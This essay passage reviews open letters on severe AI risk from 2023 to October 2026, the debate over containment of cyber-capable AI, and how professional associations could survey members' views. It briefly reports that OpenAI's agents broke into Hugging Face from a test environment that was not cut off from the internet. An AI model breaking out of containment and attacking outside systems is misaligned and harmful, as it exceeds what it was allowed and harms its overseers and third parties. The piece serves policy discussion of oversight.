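In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known letter on severe risk, a one-sentence statement that the world should treat human extinction from AI as a priority risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yoshua Bengio. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it carefully, and hosted the Bletchley Park summit that November.

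The sentence attracted so many prominent signatories because signing it committed them to very little. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign alongside one who put it at 50 per cent. Because it gave no probability and proposed no law, it could bring the subject to governments' attention but could not guide what they did next.

A September 2025 call for "red lines" was more demanding. Over 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits to what AI may do. Jackson (2025) reports in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that more than 70 organisations supported the call, many of them dedicated to AI safety. But the signatories did not specify the limits, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that American opposition would keep the call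 from achieving much.

Employees of AI companies issued their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They may know things about unreleased models that no academic does, but they also depend on the companies for their income. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The employees may have influenced them, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face by then, which was a more pressing reason.

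Individual employees have gone further in filmed interviews. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and another at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

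### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. David Lie of the University of Toronto says in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports 350 signatories from 31 countries, probably an earlier count.

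The scientists wanted developers to keep such models off external networks at first, under independent oversight. The new body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. The scientists argued that companies should adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments. Six large technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, but the scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

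This letter is much more useful than the 2023 statement, because an official can tell whether a register exists and whether a model is connected to the internet. But it leaves open how the body would make a company in an unwilling country report anything, which is the hardest political question.

Governments' known positions date from before the letter. Four days before it, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" with a system for reporting incidents. If Canada creates one, it will be hard to say how much the scientists, nearly 70 of whom were Canadian, influenced the decision.

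No AI association is known to have endorsed the 2023 statement, the employees' letter or the October letter. The October letter would have suited an association particularly well, because its request concerned standards and the reporting of failures, on which professional bodies in other fields often advise, and supporting it did not require believing that AI could cause human extinction.

### Engineering failures and apocalyptic language

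Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI.

The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented. One of them, Toby Walsh, thought that cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. He compared the proposed body to independent air accident investigators, who help an industry learn from its mistakes. Many of the crashes they investigate are also engineering failures.

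LeCun's objection is stronger against the claim that the incidents prove AI will escape human control. If a company left a system unsecured, the break-in is poor evidence of what its agents could do against a secured one. But this explanation is reassuring only if companies learn to secure their systems reliably, and several had similar failures within a few months.

Some members of the UN Scientific Panel have criticised the tone of the debate. At an event in New York on 21 September, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. According to the Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, they were answering a question about remarks such as former Anthropic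 researcher Jacob Coxon's statement that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by 2030.

Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer public, but Bengio, who has no such interest, made a similar point. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that "someone else can also shout very loudly". Three weeks later he signed the October letter, which dealt mostly with containment and incident reporting. His position is consistent, since a person can think extinction is possible and still decide not to open a conversation with a minister by raising it.

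### Letters, official positions and counted opinion

The scientists published their October letter three months after the attack on Hugging Face. By then, no association had adopted an official position on containment, though their rules would not necessarily have prevented it. At AAAI, as few as five Executive Council votes could commit the association to a position. The delay is more political than procedural, because council members have to work with colleagues who disagree and answer to members who never asked for a statement.

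An official position would probably have been milder, since a council tends to remove whatever its members dispute, but it would have lasted. If ACM's council decided that developers should report containment failures, its policy committees could repeat this in every relevant consultation, and a new president would inherit the position. The 400 scientists have no office that is obliged to follow up on their letter in 2028.

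Five council votes do not measure the opinion of an association's 6,000 members, nor do 400 signatures on an open letter measure that of the field. An association could instead publish a report showing how many of its members hold each view.

Existing expert reports only partly show what researchers think. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, which a group of experts wrote for governments in 2024, states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but does not give the number of people on each side. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any particular contributor.

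For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual, but they did not agree on a single priority. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, was among the top three concerns of only 26.8 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

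This Delphi study also shows how easily readers can misunderstand such numbers. Its definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. The organisers chose the panel, which included policy advisers and two employees of an Australian bank, so the result does not represent AI researchers.

A membership society could do better because it has a complete list of the people it wants to describe. Suppose a society with 6,400 members picks 400 at random and keeps contacting them until 300 reply, of whom 180 support a proposal. Support among the 400 must then be between 45 per cent, if everyone who did not reply is opposed, and 70 per cent, if they are all in favour. If the society instead emailed all its members and 475 chose to reply, with the same 60 per cent in favour, support among all members could in principle be anywhere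 from 4 to 97 per cent. The smaller survey would be far more informative, but it would require many follow-up calls.

When an association reports that researchers are divided, politicians can quote whichever half suits them, as they easily could with the figures on the pace of AI progress, and officials get no recommendation. But researchers are not evenly divided on everything. In 2019, 68 per cent of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and in December 2024, 72 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. An association could reasonably adopt an official position in favour of such research and publish the split on whether AI development should slow down.
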